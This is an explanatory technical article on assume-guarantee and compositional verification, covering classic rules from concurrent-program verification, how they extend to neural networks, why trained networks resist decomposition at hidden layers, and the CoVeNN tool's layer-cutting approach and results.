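# Compositional and assume-guarantee reasoning for neural networks and learned components

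## What is assume-guarantee reasoning, and what does it need from a system?

Compositional verification means proving that a system meets a requirement by proving facts about its parts and combining them, without analysing the whole system at once. Assume-guarantee reasoning is its best-known form. Researchers developed it in the early 1980s for concurrent programs, whose parts run at the same time and exchange data, and engineers have since applied it to hardware, distributed databases and flight software. Researchers now want to extend it to systems in which one part is a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following written instructions.

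Assume-guarantee reasoning is meant to reduce the computation needed for verification. In model checking, a common way to verify software, a tool explores every state that a model of the system can reach and looks for one that breaks the requirement. The number of possible states multiplies with each added part, so ten parts with a hundred states each have up to 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, states in combination. Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008), in *Learning to divide and conquer*, describe this "state explosion" as the reason model checking can become intractable for systems of realistic size.

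### The rule for two components

A component is a part of a system that the verifier analyses separately from the rest. Its interface consists of the variables through which it and the rest affect each other. A contract pairs an assumption about the component's inputs or surroundings with a guarantee about its outputs. The usual notation is a triple, ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩, which is true if every system that contains the component M and satisfies the assumption A also satisfies the property P. For two components running together, written M₁ ∥ M₂, the simplest rule has two premises and a conclusion:

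1. ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩
2. ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩
3. Therefore ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩

The word "true" in the assumption's place means that nothing is assumed: M₂ must deliver A whatever its surroundings do.

Suppose a program has two components. M₂ reads an integer x from 0 to 999 and outputs its last digit, h = x mod 10. M₁ reads h and its own setting s, also an integer from 0 to 999, and outputs y = 3h + (s mod 5). The requirement P is that y never exceeds 40. Checking the whole program at once takes 1,000 × 1,000 cases, or a million, one for each pair of x and s. Let A be the statement that h is an integer from 0 to 9. Checking that M₂ guarantees A takes 1,000 cases. Checking that M₁ satisfies P under A takes 10 × 1,000 cases, and the largest output is y = 27 + 4 = 31. The rule combines the two results to prove P for the whole program, using 11,000 cases instead of a million. The saving comes entirely from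 the narrow interface. If M₂ could output 1,000 different values, checking M₁ alone would take a million cases.

The rule is sound, meaning it never proves a false property. It is also complete, but only trivially, because whenever the property holds, M₂ itself can serve as the assumption. An assumption as detailed as M₂ saves no work, so a useful one must leave out most of M₂ and still be strong enough to show that M₁ satisfies the property.

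In this sequential arrangement, M₂ feeds M₁ and nothing flows back, so the assumption is an intermediate assertion about the values M₂ passes to M₁. The verifier proves the assertion for M₂ and assumes it when checking M₁. Namjoshi and Trefler (2000) remark that finding the right assertion may be "highly non-trivial".

### When each part relies on the other

Many systems contain a loop. For example, a controller steers a vehicle based on its position, and the position depends on how the controller steered. Each part's guarantee then holds only if the other's does, and it isn't obvious that two such conditional guarantees together imply an unconditional one.

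Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, use two small processes to show that two promises that each assume the other sometimes hold in the combined system and sometimes don't. The variables c and d both start at 0. One process repeatedly sets c to the current value of d, and the other repeatedly sets d to the current value of c. Suppose first that one process promises "c is always 0, assuming d is always 0" and the other promises the reverse. Each process keeps its promise, and both variables stay at 0 in the combined system. This follows by induction over time. Neither process can be the first to write a nonzero value, because it would have to read one beforehand, and the other process would then already have failed.

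The circular argument fails if the promises become "c eventually equals 1, assuming d eventually equals 1" and the reverse. The same two processes keep these promises, since each copies whatever the other supplies. But together they copy 0 back and forth forever, so the conclusion is false even though both premises are true. The induction doesn't apply here because a failure to do something eventually does not happen at any particular moment. Properties that can only fail at a definite moment are called safety properties, and circular arguments work best when the assumptions are safety properties.

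Safety alone is not quite enough, because there must also be a step in time between assumption and guarantee. Suppose wires c and d are joined so that they are equal at every instant, with no delay. "c is 0 if d is 0" and "d is 0 if c is 0" are both true, but they stay true when both wires are at 1, so they don't prove that either wire is 0. *Open Systems in TLA* (Abadi and Lamport, 1994) includes the time step in the meaning of a contract. If the environment satisfies the assumption for the first n states, the component must satisfy its guarantee for the first n + 1. When n = 0, the guarantee must hold in the first state with nothing assumed, which is the base case of an induction, and each later n gives one more step.

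The label "circular" also covers a simpler rule, used by Păsăreanu and colleagues, in which a chain of assumptions ends at the component where it began. The verifier checks this component twice, the last time with no assumption. The rule is the sequential one applied repeatedly, and it needs no induction over time.

Abadi and Lamport trace the strong form of the rule, which allows components to rely on each other, to Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy, who stated it in 1981 for processes that exchange messages. Cliff Jones developed assumptions and guarantees for programs with shared memory in 1983. In the mid-1980s, Amir Pnueli was the first to write them in temporal logic, a language for stating what is always or eventually true.

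### Finding the assumption

For a long time people wrote the assumptions by hand. In the small program above, several assumptions would work. M₁ satisfies P as long as 3h + 4 ≤ 40, which for whole numbers means h ≤ 12. This is the weakest assumption of M₁, the loosest condition on its surroundings under which it still satisfies P. Any upper bound on h from 9 to 12 completes the proof. A bound of 5 is too strong because M₂ violates it, and a bound of 20 is too weak because y could then reach 64. The whole program satisfies P exactly when M₂ satisfies the weakest assumption.

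For components that act over time, an assumption is a set of permitted sequences of actions, which can be described by a finite automaton (a machine with finitely many states that accepts or rejects a sequence). Păsăreanu and colleagues automated the search for an assumption with L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning an unknown automaton. L* needs a "teacher" that can answer two kinds of query: whether a given sequence belongs to the target, and whether a conjectured automaton is correct. Here the teacher is a model checker, and the target is the weakest assumption of M₁. To answer a query about one sequence, the tool runs M₁ on that sequence alone and checks whether P holds. To answer a query about a conjecture A, it checks the two premises of the rule. If M₁ violates P under A, then A is too weak, and the tool returns the violating sequence to L* as a correction. If M₂ violates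 A, the tool replays the violating sequence on M₁. If P fails, the system has a real error; if P holds, A was too strict. The process stops at the weakest assumption at the latest, and often earlier. If the automaton for the weakest assumption has n states, L* makes at most n − 1 wrong conjectures.

Their worked example is a channel with a sending part and a receiving part, whose inputs and outputs must alternate. The first conjectured assumption allowed the sequence input, send, acknowledge, input, which has no output between the two inputs. The second passed both checks. When they changed the receiving part to accept several sends before producing an output, the search took two more rounds and ended at the weakest assumption.

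A smaller interface led to a smaller assumption. In a system where two clients compete for one resource through a server, the full interface has eight actions, and L* produced an assumption with eight states. Four of those actions (each client's grant and cancel) were enough to prove that the clients never hold the resource at the same time, and using only these, L* produced an assumption with three states.

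### How often the split pays

Păsăreanu and colleagues conclude that learned assumptions can make verification significantly more scalable. But when they compared decomposition into many components with a check of the whole system, the whole-system check was faster in every case but one, often by a factor of ten or more. The exception was a six-user model of resource-sharing software for NASA's Mars rovers, where the decomposed proof finished in about 92 seconds and used 47 megabytes, while the whole-system check exceeded its limits. The researchers had deliberately picked some of the harder properties.

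Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008) studied the question more systematically in *Breaking up is hard to do*. For a set of systems and properties, they tried every way of dividing each system in two, with assumptions learned automatically, and repeated the experiment on two verifiers as they increased the number of repeated tasks. Assume-guarantee reasoning handled larger systems than a direct check in only a few cases, and those systems were only a few sizes larger. They call the results discouraging. The study suggests that we can't presume dividing a problem makes it easier, but it covers only finite-state models and two-way splits, so it doesn't show that a given large system has no good decomposition.

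Lamport, who co-authored the theorems above, is harsher still. In *Composition*, he argues that compositional reasoning is "of little use" once the underlying mathematics is made explicit. More recent work gives some reason to doubt this. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Dardik and Kang (2025) look for an invariant, a set of states that a system never leaves once it is inside, for each component instead of one for the whole system. They obtained an invariant for an industrial protocol used at the database company MongoDB, a case they say is beyond all existing automatic techniques. The search was semi-automatic, and this is one of only two case studies, but the gain seems to come from the protocol having parts with distinct jobs.

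Four needs follow from this record. The parts must share few interface variables, because the check of each part has to cover everything the interface allows. Each part must have a purpose that somebody can state, because otherwise there is nothing to guarantee. The server in the example above grants the resource to one client at a time, and its contract is little more than a precise statement of that purpose. A person or an algorithm must be able to write the assumptions in a form much simpler than the component they replace. *You assume, we guarantee* (Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani, 1998) found that success or failure depended on this. Finally, there must be a way to check both that M₁ works under the assumption and that M₂ satisfies it. Without the second check, the proof shows only that M₁ works if M₂ satisfies the assumption.

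### Neural networks and their verifiers

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers made up of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the outputs fit the training examples.

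A neural network verifier takes a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of outputs, and tries to prove that f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. This verification query already has the form of an assume-guarantee triple, with X as the assumption and Y as the guarantee. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018), Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu propose contracts for autonomous systems that contain neural networks, and give examples from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. ACAS Xu uses 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons across six hidden layers. One property proved is that every input within a distance of 0.28 from a certain point leads to the advisory "clear of conflict", where distance is the sum of the absolute differences in the five rescaled inputs. Testing could not establish this, because the region contains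 infinitely many points.

Such proofs take a lot of computation. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Many verifiers therefore begin with bound propagation, a fast approximation that carries a range of possible values forward through the network.

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The output is y = h₁ + h₂. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so after the ReLU both neurons lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. A verifier can use these bounds to prove that y ≤ 5, but not that y ≤ 3, which is also true because y never exceeds 2. The range from 0 to 4 is an over-approximation, meaning that it contains every value y can take and some that it cannot. The method is therefore sound, but it cannot prove some true statements. Here it fails because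 the intermediate assertion "both neurons lie between 0 and 2" is correct but doesn't rule out both being 2 at once, which is impossible because h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1 and h₂ only when x₂ = −1.

An exact verifier can recover the lost fact by splitting into cases according to whether each neuron's sum is positive. If both sums are positive, y = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is, y equals x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, which is also at most 2, and if neither is, y is 0. Two neurons give four cases, but the 300 neurons of a single ACAS Xu network give up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

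## Why does a trained network offer no natural module boundaries?

A verifier can cut a feed-forward network, in which values move from layer to layer and never return, between any two neighbouring layers. Call everything before the cut N₁ and everything after it N₂. The network then maps an input x to N₂(N₁(x)), and the interface consists of the values h = N₁(x) at the cut. This is the sequential arrangement of two components, so the sequential rule applies to every feed-forward network:

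1. N₁(x) lies in A for every x in X.
2. N₂(h) lies in Y for every h in A.
3. Therefore N₂(N₁(x)) lies in Y for every x in X.

Each premise is an ordinary query for a neural network verifier. An ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers, so it can be cut this way in six places.

The rule does not specify A, but A must contain the image of X, meaning every hidden value that N₁ can produce from an input in X. A must also lie inside the weakest assumption of N₂, which here is the set of all h that N₂ maps into Y. A saves work only if it is much simpler than the component it replaces, and several features of trained networks make such an A hard to find.

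### Nobody specified the hidden layer

A programmer who writes a function to compute the distance between two points declares in its signature that it takes two positions and returns one length in metres. People who write code that calls the function rely on this signature, and the function's inner workings stay private. A verifier can therefore start from a guarantee such as "the result is a length and is never negative".

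Training constrains only a network's outputs, so its hidden neurons can take any values that lead to good outputs. No specification defines what value a given hidden neuron should have, so a person or a tool has to invent the intermediate assertions. Finding good assumptions is hard for any system, and for a network there are also no designer's intentions to guide the search. CoVeNN, a tool that verifies a network in pieces, has to generate its own assertions.

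Some researchers conclude that the inside of a network is the wrong place to look for module boundaries. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, study a car that a network steers along a road in a crosswind. Their model of the road and the conventional software defines distance and velocity. The network processes the same quantities, but they consider its internal representation opaque, and they write that a network "admits no semantically meaningful decomposition". Their proofs therefore treat the whole network as one component, because its inputs (two sensor readings) and its output (one change of velocity) do have a physical meaning.

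### Simple assertions lose relations between neurons

The simplest assertion about a hidden layer gives each neuron a range. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, the hidden layer copies it twice, so that h = (x, x), and the output is y = h₁ − h₂. The true output is always 0. The ranges, 0 to 1 for both neurons, are exact, but they leave out the fact that h₁ = h₂. A verifier that checks N₂ using only these ranges must allow for h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, or the reverse, so it can prove only that y lies between −1 and 1. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh et al., 2022) uses the same subtraction to show how interval bounds go wrong on a network that computes 0.

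Adding the assertion h₁ = h₂ completes the proof. The relation is obvious here, but a layer of 50 neurons has 1,225 pairs, and the relation that matters may involve three neurons or thirty. Some verifiers avoid the loss by writing each neuron's bounds as formulas in the network's inputs, so that x − x cancels. This works when one program analyses the whole network, but it helps less with a proof in two parts, because the check of N₂ must then track the input x as well as the hidden values, and the cut no longer separates the two parts.

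A verifier that cuts a network after every layer and passes on only the range of each value loses more precision as the network gets deeper. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) proves that these ranges can grow exponentially compared with the true ones, even when each layer only rotates its values. For example, suppose each layer has two neurons and turns its input by 45 degrees, and the first input is a square whose sides run from −1 to 1. The smallest upright box around the turned square is √2 times as wide as the original. The next layer turns that box, and the box around the result is wider by the same factor again. After eight layers, the true set is the original square again, but the ranges are 16 times too wide. Adding constants can keep all the values positive, so that the ReLUs change nothing.

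### Exact assertions can be enormous

At the other extreme, the verifier could use the image itself as the assertion. This loses no information, but the image of even a simple input set can have a complicated shape. For example, if x ranges from −1 to 1, with h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), then at least one of h₁ and h₂ is always 0. The image is therefore L-shaped, with one arm from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and the other from (0, 0) to (0, 1).

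Suppose N₂ outputs the smaller of the two values, which it can compute with one more ReLU as h₁ − ReLU(h₁ − h₂). The true output is always 0, but separate ranges allow any output up to 1. A convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points, so the tightest convex assertion is the triangle that joins the ends of the L. This triangle contains the point (0.5, 0.5), so it still allows an output of 0.5. To prove that the output is 0, the assertion has to follow the L, which takes two convex pieces.

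Adding neurons can multiply the number of pieces in a layer's image. A polytope is a region with flat sides, such as a box or a triangle. Within any region of inputs where no neuron's sum changes sign, a ReLU layer is a linear map, so it sends a polytope to a polytope. The layer's image is the union of these polytopes, one for each sign pattern that can occur. Repeating the L-shaped example with 25 separate inputs gives a layer of 50 neurons whose image has 2²⁵ (33,554,432) pieces. Later layers can split each piece again. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey, describes the exact method as sound and complete but notes that it does not scale because the number of polytopes grows exponentially with each layer.

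The number of pieces is usually far below the worst case. In the first hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network, each of the 50 neurons divides the five-dimensional input space along one flat boundary, and 50 such boundaries make at most about 2.4 million regions, far fewer than the 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) conceivable sign patterns. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) notes that many patterns never occur, and that a parallel algorithm can list every polytope for networks with thousands of neurons, though most modern networks are at least ten times larger. Even with a complete list, the verifier must still check N₂ on every polytope, which is much the same case analysis it would have done without a cut.

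An image with many pieces can still have a short description if it is regular. The 33 million pieces above satisfy one short rule, "in each pair of neurons, at least one is 0", together with ranges for the neurons. The rule is easy to find because the example was built to follow it. In a trained network, nobody knows in advance whether such a rule exists.

### Hidden coordinates are arbitrary

A hidden layer of n ReLU neurons contributes a₁·ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₙ·ReLU(wₙ·x + bₙ) to the next layer, where wⱼ and bⱼ are the incoming weights and bias of neuron j and aⱼ is the vector of its outgoing weights. Reordering the neurons, together with their weights and biases, leaves the sum unchanged because it only reorders the terms. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive α and dividing its outgoing weights by α also leaves the sum unchanged, because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z).

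Scaling and reordering both change the hidden values. If the first neuron ranges from 0 to 2 and α is 10, scaling makes it range from 0 to 20, so the assertion h₁ ≤ 2 becomes false although every output stays the same. Swapping the first two neurons can also make the assertion false. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts n! orderings for a layer of n neurons, which is about 3 × 10⁶⁴ for 50 neurons. Reordering preserves the outputs for any neuron function, but scaling does not preserve them for smooth functions such as the sigmoid and tanh, which flatten out at large values.

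A programmer can likewise store a length in centimetres inside a function without changing what the function does. The function's signature keeps such changes internal, because callers depend on the declared order and units. At a cut in a network, only the weights of N₂ depend on the order and scale of the activations, and training adjusts those weights too.

This matters when the network changes, but it doesn't make a proof about one fixed network harder, since the weights settle the order and scale of the neurons. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) observes that networks trained on the same data from different starting weights compute similar functions but lie far apart in their weights, and may be close once someone matches up their neurons. After retraining, an engineer therefore can't assume that an old assertion about neuron 17 still concerns the same quantity, or any quantity.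 A contract on the network's outputs keeps its meaning through retraining, though someone must prove it again.

### Most cuts are wide

The server in the earlier resource-sharing example needed an interface of four actions. An ACAS Xu network takes five numbers as input, and any cut between its layers creates an interface of 50 numbers, ten times as wide as the input.

Residual connections widen some cuts further. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so the block turns h into h + g(h), where g stands for the layers inside it. A cut between two blocks exposes only h, but a cut inside a block exposes both the partly processed values and h, which is added back at the end of the block. If each has 50 entries, the interface has 100 variables. Many large networks, including transformer language models, use residual connections throughout and carry a wide vector that each block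 updates from one end to the other.

The verifier could drop most of these variables if each neuron held one quantity and N₂ used only a few of those neurons for the property. But a quantity is usually spread over many neurons. For example, if a network stores a speed s and a distance d as h₁ = s + d and h₂ = s − d, a statement about the speed alone has to include both neurons, because s = (h₁ + h₂)/2. If the speed is spread over 50 neurons, the statement has to include all 50.

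### How much modular structure do trained networks have?

Researchers have measured whether training produces modules without anyone asking for them. In Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, the measure depends on the weights alone. They treat each neuron as a point and each weight as a link whose strength is the weight's absolute value, and an algorithm divides the points into 12 groups with as little link strength between groups as it can manage. As a baseline they shuffle the weights within each layer and repeat the procedure. Dividing their scores by 12 gives roughly the share of a group's link strength that crosses its border:

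| Network | Trained | Weights shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, 90% of weights removed | 74% | 77% |
| The same, also trained with dropout | 70% | 77% |
| The same, started from grouped weights, without dropout | 48% | 77% |
| VGG-16, photographs | 65% | 68% |
| ResNet-50, photographs | 34% | 35% |
| Inception-V3, photographs | 24% | 24% |

The trained networks are more modular than chance, and for the photograph classifiers the difference is statistically significant, but it is small. The low figure for Inception-V3 comes mostly from its hand-designed parallel branches, since shuffling the weights hardly changes it. In the digit classifier, 70% of the link strength still crosses the borders between groups, which is far from a narrow interface. Starting training from weights already arranged in groups brought that share down to about half with no loss of accuracy, but the method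 did much less for convolutional image networks. The scaling problem also affects the score. Filan and colleagues note that training could improve it just by rescaling ReLU neurons, which makes the network no more modular "in any real sense", so they fix each neuron's scale when they train networks to improve the score.

Groups of strongly linked neurons need not do separate jobs. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) look for the jobs directly by freezing a trained network and searching for the smallest set of weights that still performs one subtask. One of their networks had to add two pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d. When they removed the weights used for the first pair, accuracy on that pair fell to 20%, while accuracy on the second stayed at 94%. The network had learned addition twice, in nearly separate sets of weights. This is a kind of modularity,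 but it takes more work to verify. A program would contain one addition function, and one proof would cover every call to it. Here each copy needs its own proof, and nothing ensures that the two copies make the same errors.

Other researchers change the training to produce modules. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) reports that increasing a training penalty splits networks that navigate small game worlds into separate modules for horizontal and vertical movement. A person can name these modules, which counts against the claim that no meaningful decomposition exists. However, the networks' performance collapses once the penalty passes a certain level. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that enforcing grouped weights harmed accuracy and didn't give the groups meaningful roles. Filan and colleagues, by contrast,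 found an improvement without a loss of accuracy, perhaps because they used the easier test of classifying digits and small pictures of clothing.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) challenge Daggitt and colleagues most directly in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They argue that modules can exist in combinations of neurons even when no single neuron specialises, as in the example where s is half the sum of h₁ and h₂. They trained recurrent networks, which feed their hidden values back at every time step, on 11 small cognitive tasks. They then looked for two sets of hidden coordinates such that erasing either one damages one task and spares the other. Networks with tanh neurons scored 0.00 for this separation when the sets had to consist of whole neurons, 0.37 when the hidden values could be rotated, and 0.47 when a more general linear map was allowed.

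They found a similar pattern for a picture's content and artistic style in the image classifier Swin-Base. In the coordinates fitted to style, a picture's nearest neighbours shared its style 16 times as often as in the coordinates fitted to content. With whole neurons, the ratio was 1.1. For image and language models, they tested only which examples lie close together, and did not erase anything to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

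A proof could use such coordinates. If Q is an invertible linear map, a verifier can insert Q and then its inverse at the cut without changing the network, and state the assertion about Qh instead of h. The assertion can then describe quantities that are spread over many neurons, which suggests that Daggitt and colleagues put their point too strongly. They reason that a network represents knowledge as numbers instead of readable symbols, but so does much ordinary numerical software, which people can decompose because somebody recorded what the numbers mean. Saha and colleagues supplied that record by choosing the two functions in advance and fitting Q to them.

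These measurements do not establish a contract. The separation is partial, and the coordinates left over after fitting both functions also carry information that the tasks use, so an interface that kept only one set would omit some of that information. The scores are also averages over test data, whereas a guarantee needs a bound, for every allowed input, on how much one set of coordinates can influence the other function. Neither erasing coordinates nor comparing neighbours provides that bound.

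## What is gained by cutting a network into layers for verification?

Bound propagation already works through a network layer by layer, proving each layer's neuron ranges from those of the layer before and then assuming them for the layer after. Cutting a network by hand and passing ranges across the cut repeats this step, so it doesn't make the proof more precise.

The main potential benefit of cutting a network into layers is lower memory use, but the proof is less precise than with stronger forms of bound propagation. Those methods bound each neuron by linear formulas and rewrite the formulas backward through the network until they refer only to the inputs. A cut stops this rewriting early.

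### Memory and cases

The backward rewriting needs tables of coefficients, with a row for every neuron the verifier is bounding and a column for every neuron the formulas currently refer to. Between two layers of 32,000 neurons each, a full table has about a billion entries and takes 4 gigabytes. The ranges at a cut through 32,000 neurons are only 64,000 numbers, or about a quarter of a megabyte. A program that verifies the pieces one after another needs only enough memory for the largest piece and the ranges at the cuts.

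This matters because the leading verifiers run on graphics processors (GPUs), which usually have much less memory than the computers that host them. αβ-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition from 2021 to 2024, has to fit the network's weights and the coefficient tables on a single GPU. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes a layer with 262,144 neurons and 4,096 inputs whose weights alone take about 4 gigabytes.

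A cut can also reduce the number of cases. Suppose ten neurons before the cut and ten after it can each be on either side of zero. An exact verifier may have to consider 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations in the whole network, but only 2 × 2¹⁰, or 2,048, in the two halves. As with the last-digit program in the first section, the numbers of cases add instead of multiplying. But the verifier has to merge all the cases of N₁ into one set of ranges before it starts on N₂, which loses precision.

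### How CoVeNN finds its ranges

*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) presents CoVeNN, which is designed to get the memory saving from splitting a network without losing too much precision. CoVeNN calls an existing verifier on each piece of the network, with no new method for analysing neurons, and tries to improve the ranges that connect the pieces.

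Their worked example is a small network with two inputs, three hidden layers and two outputs. The input x₁ lies between −2 and 2, x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and the property to verify is that y₁ is always greater than y₂. They suppose that the verifier has run out of memory on the whole network.

CoVeNN first chooses where to cut the network. It prefers to cut at the input of a layer, because existing verifiers handle such pieces well. It also favors narrow cuts, which leave fewer neurons to make assertions about, and late cuts, which Duong and colleagues expect to make the ranges more precise. It makes each piece as large as the verifier can handle, so that there are few pieces. In the example, it makes one cut, at the hidden neurons n₂₁ and n₂₂.

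Next, the verifier computes coarse ranges for the neurons at the cut. Here it proves that n₂₁ lies between −5 and 5 and n₂₂ between −10 and 10. CoVeNN then checks N₂ under these ranges. If this check succeeded, the proof would be finished, but it fails because the ranges allow hidden values for which y₁ is not greater than y₂.

CoVeNN then looks for tighter ranges. It samples inputs from the allowed region and uses the network's gradient to adjust them step by step, trying to push each neuron at the cut as low and as high as possible. This gives −2 to 2 for n₂₁ and −4 to 4 for n₂₂. N₁ produces these values on actual inputs, so the true ranges are at least this wide, and probably wider because other inputs may produce more extreme values.

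The true limits therefore lie somewhere between the sampled and the proved ones, and CoVeNN guesses a point in between. If L_s and U_s are the sampled limits of a neuron and L_o and U_o the proved ones, the guess is

L = L_s − F·(L_s − L_o) and U = U_s + F·(U_o − U_s),

where F is a number between 0 and 1. With F = 0 the guess is the sampled range, and with F = 1 it is the proved range. The example uses −3 to 3 for n₂₁ and −5 to 5 for n₂₂. These numbers are only illustrative, since the formula with F = 1/3 gives 3 for n₂₁ but 6 for n₂₂.

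The verifier now tries to prove the guess for N₁, and in the example it fails. But a verifier of this kind also returns a bound that shows how close it came. When it tries to prove that n₂₁ + 3 is never negative, it proves only that n₂₁ + 3 is at least −1, so n₂₁ is at least −4. Similarly, a bound of −2 on n₂₂ + 5 means that n₂₂ is at least −7. The upper limits are found the same way, and CoVeNN replaces the failed guess with −4 to 4 for n₂₁ and −7 to 7 for n₂₂. The verifier has already proved these ranges, so CoVeNN doesn't need to check them again.

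Finally, CoVeNN checks N₂ under the repaired ranges. In the example, this check succeeds, and the two results together prove that y₁ > y₂ for every allowed input. If it had failed, CoVeNN would have started another round of sampling, guessing and repair from the tighter ranges, up to a limit that the user sets.

The guess only determines which range the verifier tries to prove. CoVeNN passes on only ranges that the verifier has proved, so poor samples can waste time but cannot make a false property look true, as long as the underlying verifier is sound. The verifier can improve on its own coarse ranges because it now has a specific statement to prove, and it can divide that statement into cases instead of making one quick pass over the whole layer.

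Proving tight limits for every neuron in a wide layer would take too long, so in each round CoVeNN selects a fixed number of neurons with the widest ranges and leaves the limits of the others unchanged. This number affected the results more than F did. CoVeNN proved 83 properties with 64 neurons per round, up to 95 with 128, and 91 or 92 with 256, where the extra work used up the time limit. Changing F from 1/3 to 1/2 at 128 neurons changed the total by only one property.

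### The experiments

Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN on seven networks with 20 properties each. Four are ResNets that classify small colour pictures into ten categories. Their properties are local robustness properties, which state that small changes to a given picture never change the network's answer. The other three are variational autoencoders, which compress a picture into a small code and rebuild it. Their properties state that if the input pixels change slightly, every pixel of the rebuilt picture stays within a set distance of the original.

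All runs used one GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory, a limit of one hour per property and at most four rounds. The comparison was with NeuralSAT and αβ-CROWN, which had been the two best tools in the 2024 competition, each running alone on the whole network. Duong and colleagues also ran CoVeNN on top of each of them, and ran it once without the refinement, so that it stopped after the coarse ranges. Each entry below is the number of properties proved out of 20:

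| Network | Layers | Pieces | NeuralSAT alone | αβ-CROWN alone | CoVeNN, no refinement | CoVeNN with NeuralSAT | CoVeNN with αβ-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, base | 20 | 1–2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 20 | 4 |
| Autoencoder, wide | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Autoencoder, deep | 28 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| ResNet, 6 blocks | 20 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| ResNet, 12 blocks | 38 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
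| ResNet, 18 blocks | 56 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 18 | 17 |
| ResNet, 36 blocks | 110 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| All | | | 14 | 11 | 45 | 95 | 59 |

The column for pieces refers to CoVeNN with NeuralSAT. Duong and colleagues give the same totals of 14, 45 and 95 in their conference slides. The total for αβ-CROWN and the counts for each network come from the version they submitted for review.

CoVeNN divided the 110-layer ResNet into only three pieces and proved 13 of the 20 properties, while neither tool alone proved any. Fewer cuts mean fewer places where the proof loses precision, and three pieces were enough for the verification to fit in memory.

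Duong and colleagues report in their abstract that CoVeNN verifies "nearly 7 times more problems" than leading verifiers (95 versus 14). That ratio depends on the choice of networks. They chose networks that existing tools could not handle, and NeuralSAT on its own scored zero on five of the seven. On the one ResNet that fits in memory whole, CoVeNN made no cuts and proved as many properties as the verifier it was using. A GPU with twice the memory would probably have raised the baseline.

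In a second experiment, Duong and colleagues isolated the effect of size by testing ten properties on each of several ResNets with increasing numbers of blocks. With 3, 6 and 9 blocks, all three tools finished on every property and proved nearly the same number of them. With 12, 18 and 36 blocks, the other two verifiers ran out of memory on all ten properties, while CoVeNN finished and proved 7, 8 and 6 of them, respectively. Moving the work to the computer's 128 gigabytes of main memory did not help, because the operating system stopped the verifiers or a single pass of bound propagation took more than half an hour.

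The networks are also small by current standards. The largest has about a million neurons but only 706,000 weights and constants, because a convolutional layer uses the same few weights at every position of the image. All seven use only ReLU neurons. According to the slides, ranges make the method work with any activation function. The logic supports this, but the experiments don't test it.

### What the cuts did not solve

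No tool in the study proved the other 42 properties. Memory cannot be the only reason, because nine of them concern the ResNet with 6 blocks, which fits entirely on the GPU. Some of the 42 may be false, since Duong and colleagues generated the properties without knowing whether they were true. CoVeNN could not have shown that a property was false, because it returns only "proved" or "unknown".

When the check of N₂ fails, the verifier may find a hidden value h that lies within the ranges and leads to a wrong output. This h shows that the network is wrong only if N₁ can produce it from an allowed input. Păsăreanu and colleagues had the same problem with learned assumptions and solved it by replaying the failing sequence of actions on the other component, which is quick. In a layered network, the replay would run backward, from h to an input that produces it, and finding such an input is itself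 a verification problem.

Counterexamples could still help choose which neurons to tighten, and Duong and colleagues plan to use them for this. The present rule, which picks the neurons with the widest ranges, is crude because a neuron with a wide range may hardly affect the output, and the width depends partly on the neuron's arbitrary scale.

Refinement is also limited, because even the exact range of every neuron may be too weak an assertion. In the earlier network with y = h₁ + h₂, the ranges from 0 to 2 are already exact, but they cannot prove that y ≤ 3. Splitting N₂ into more cases does not help, because the missing fact is about N₁.

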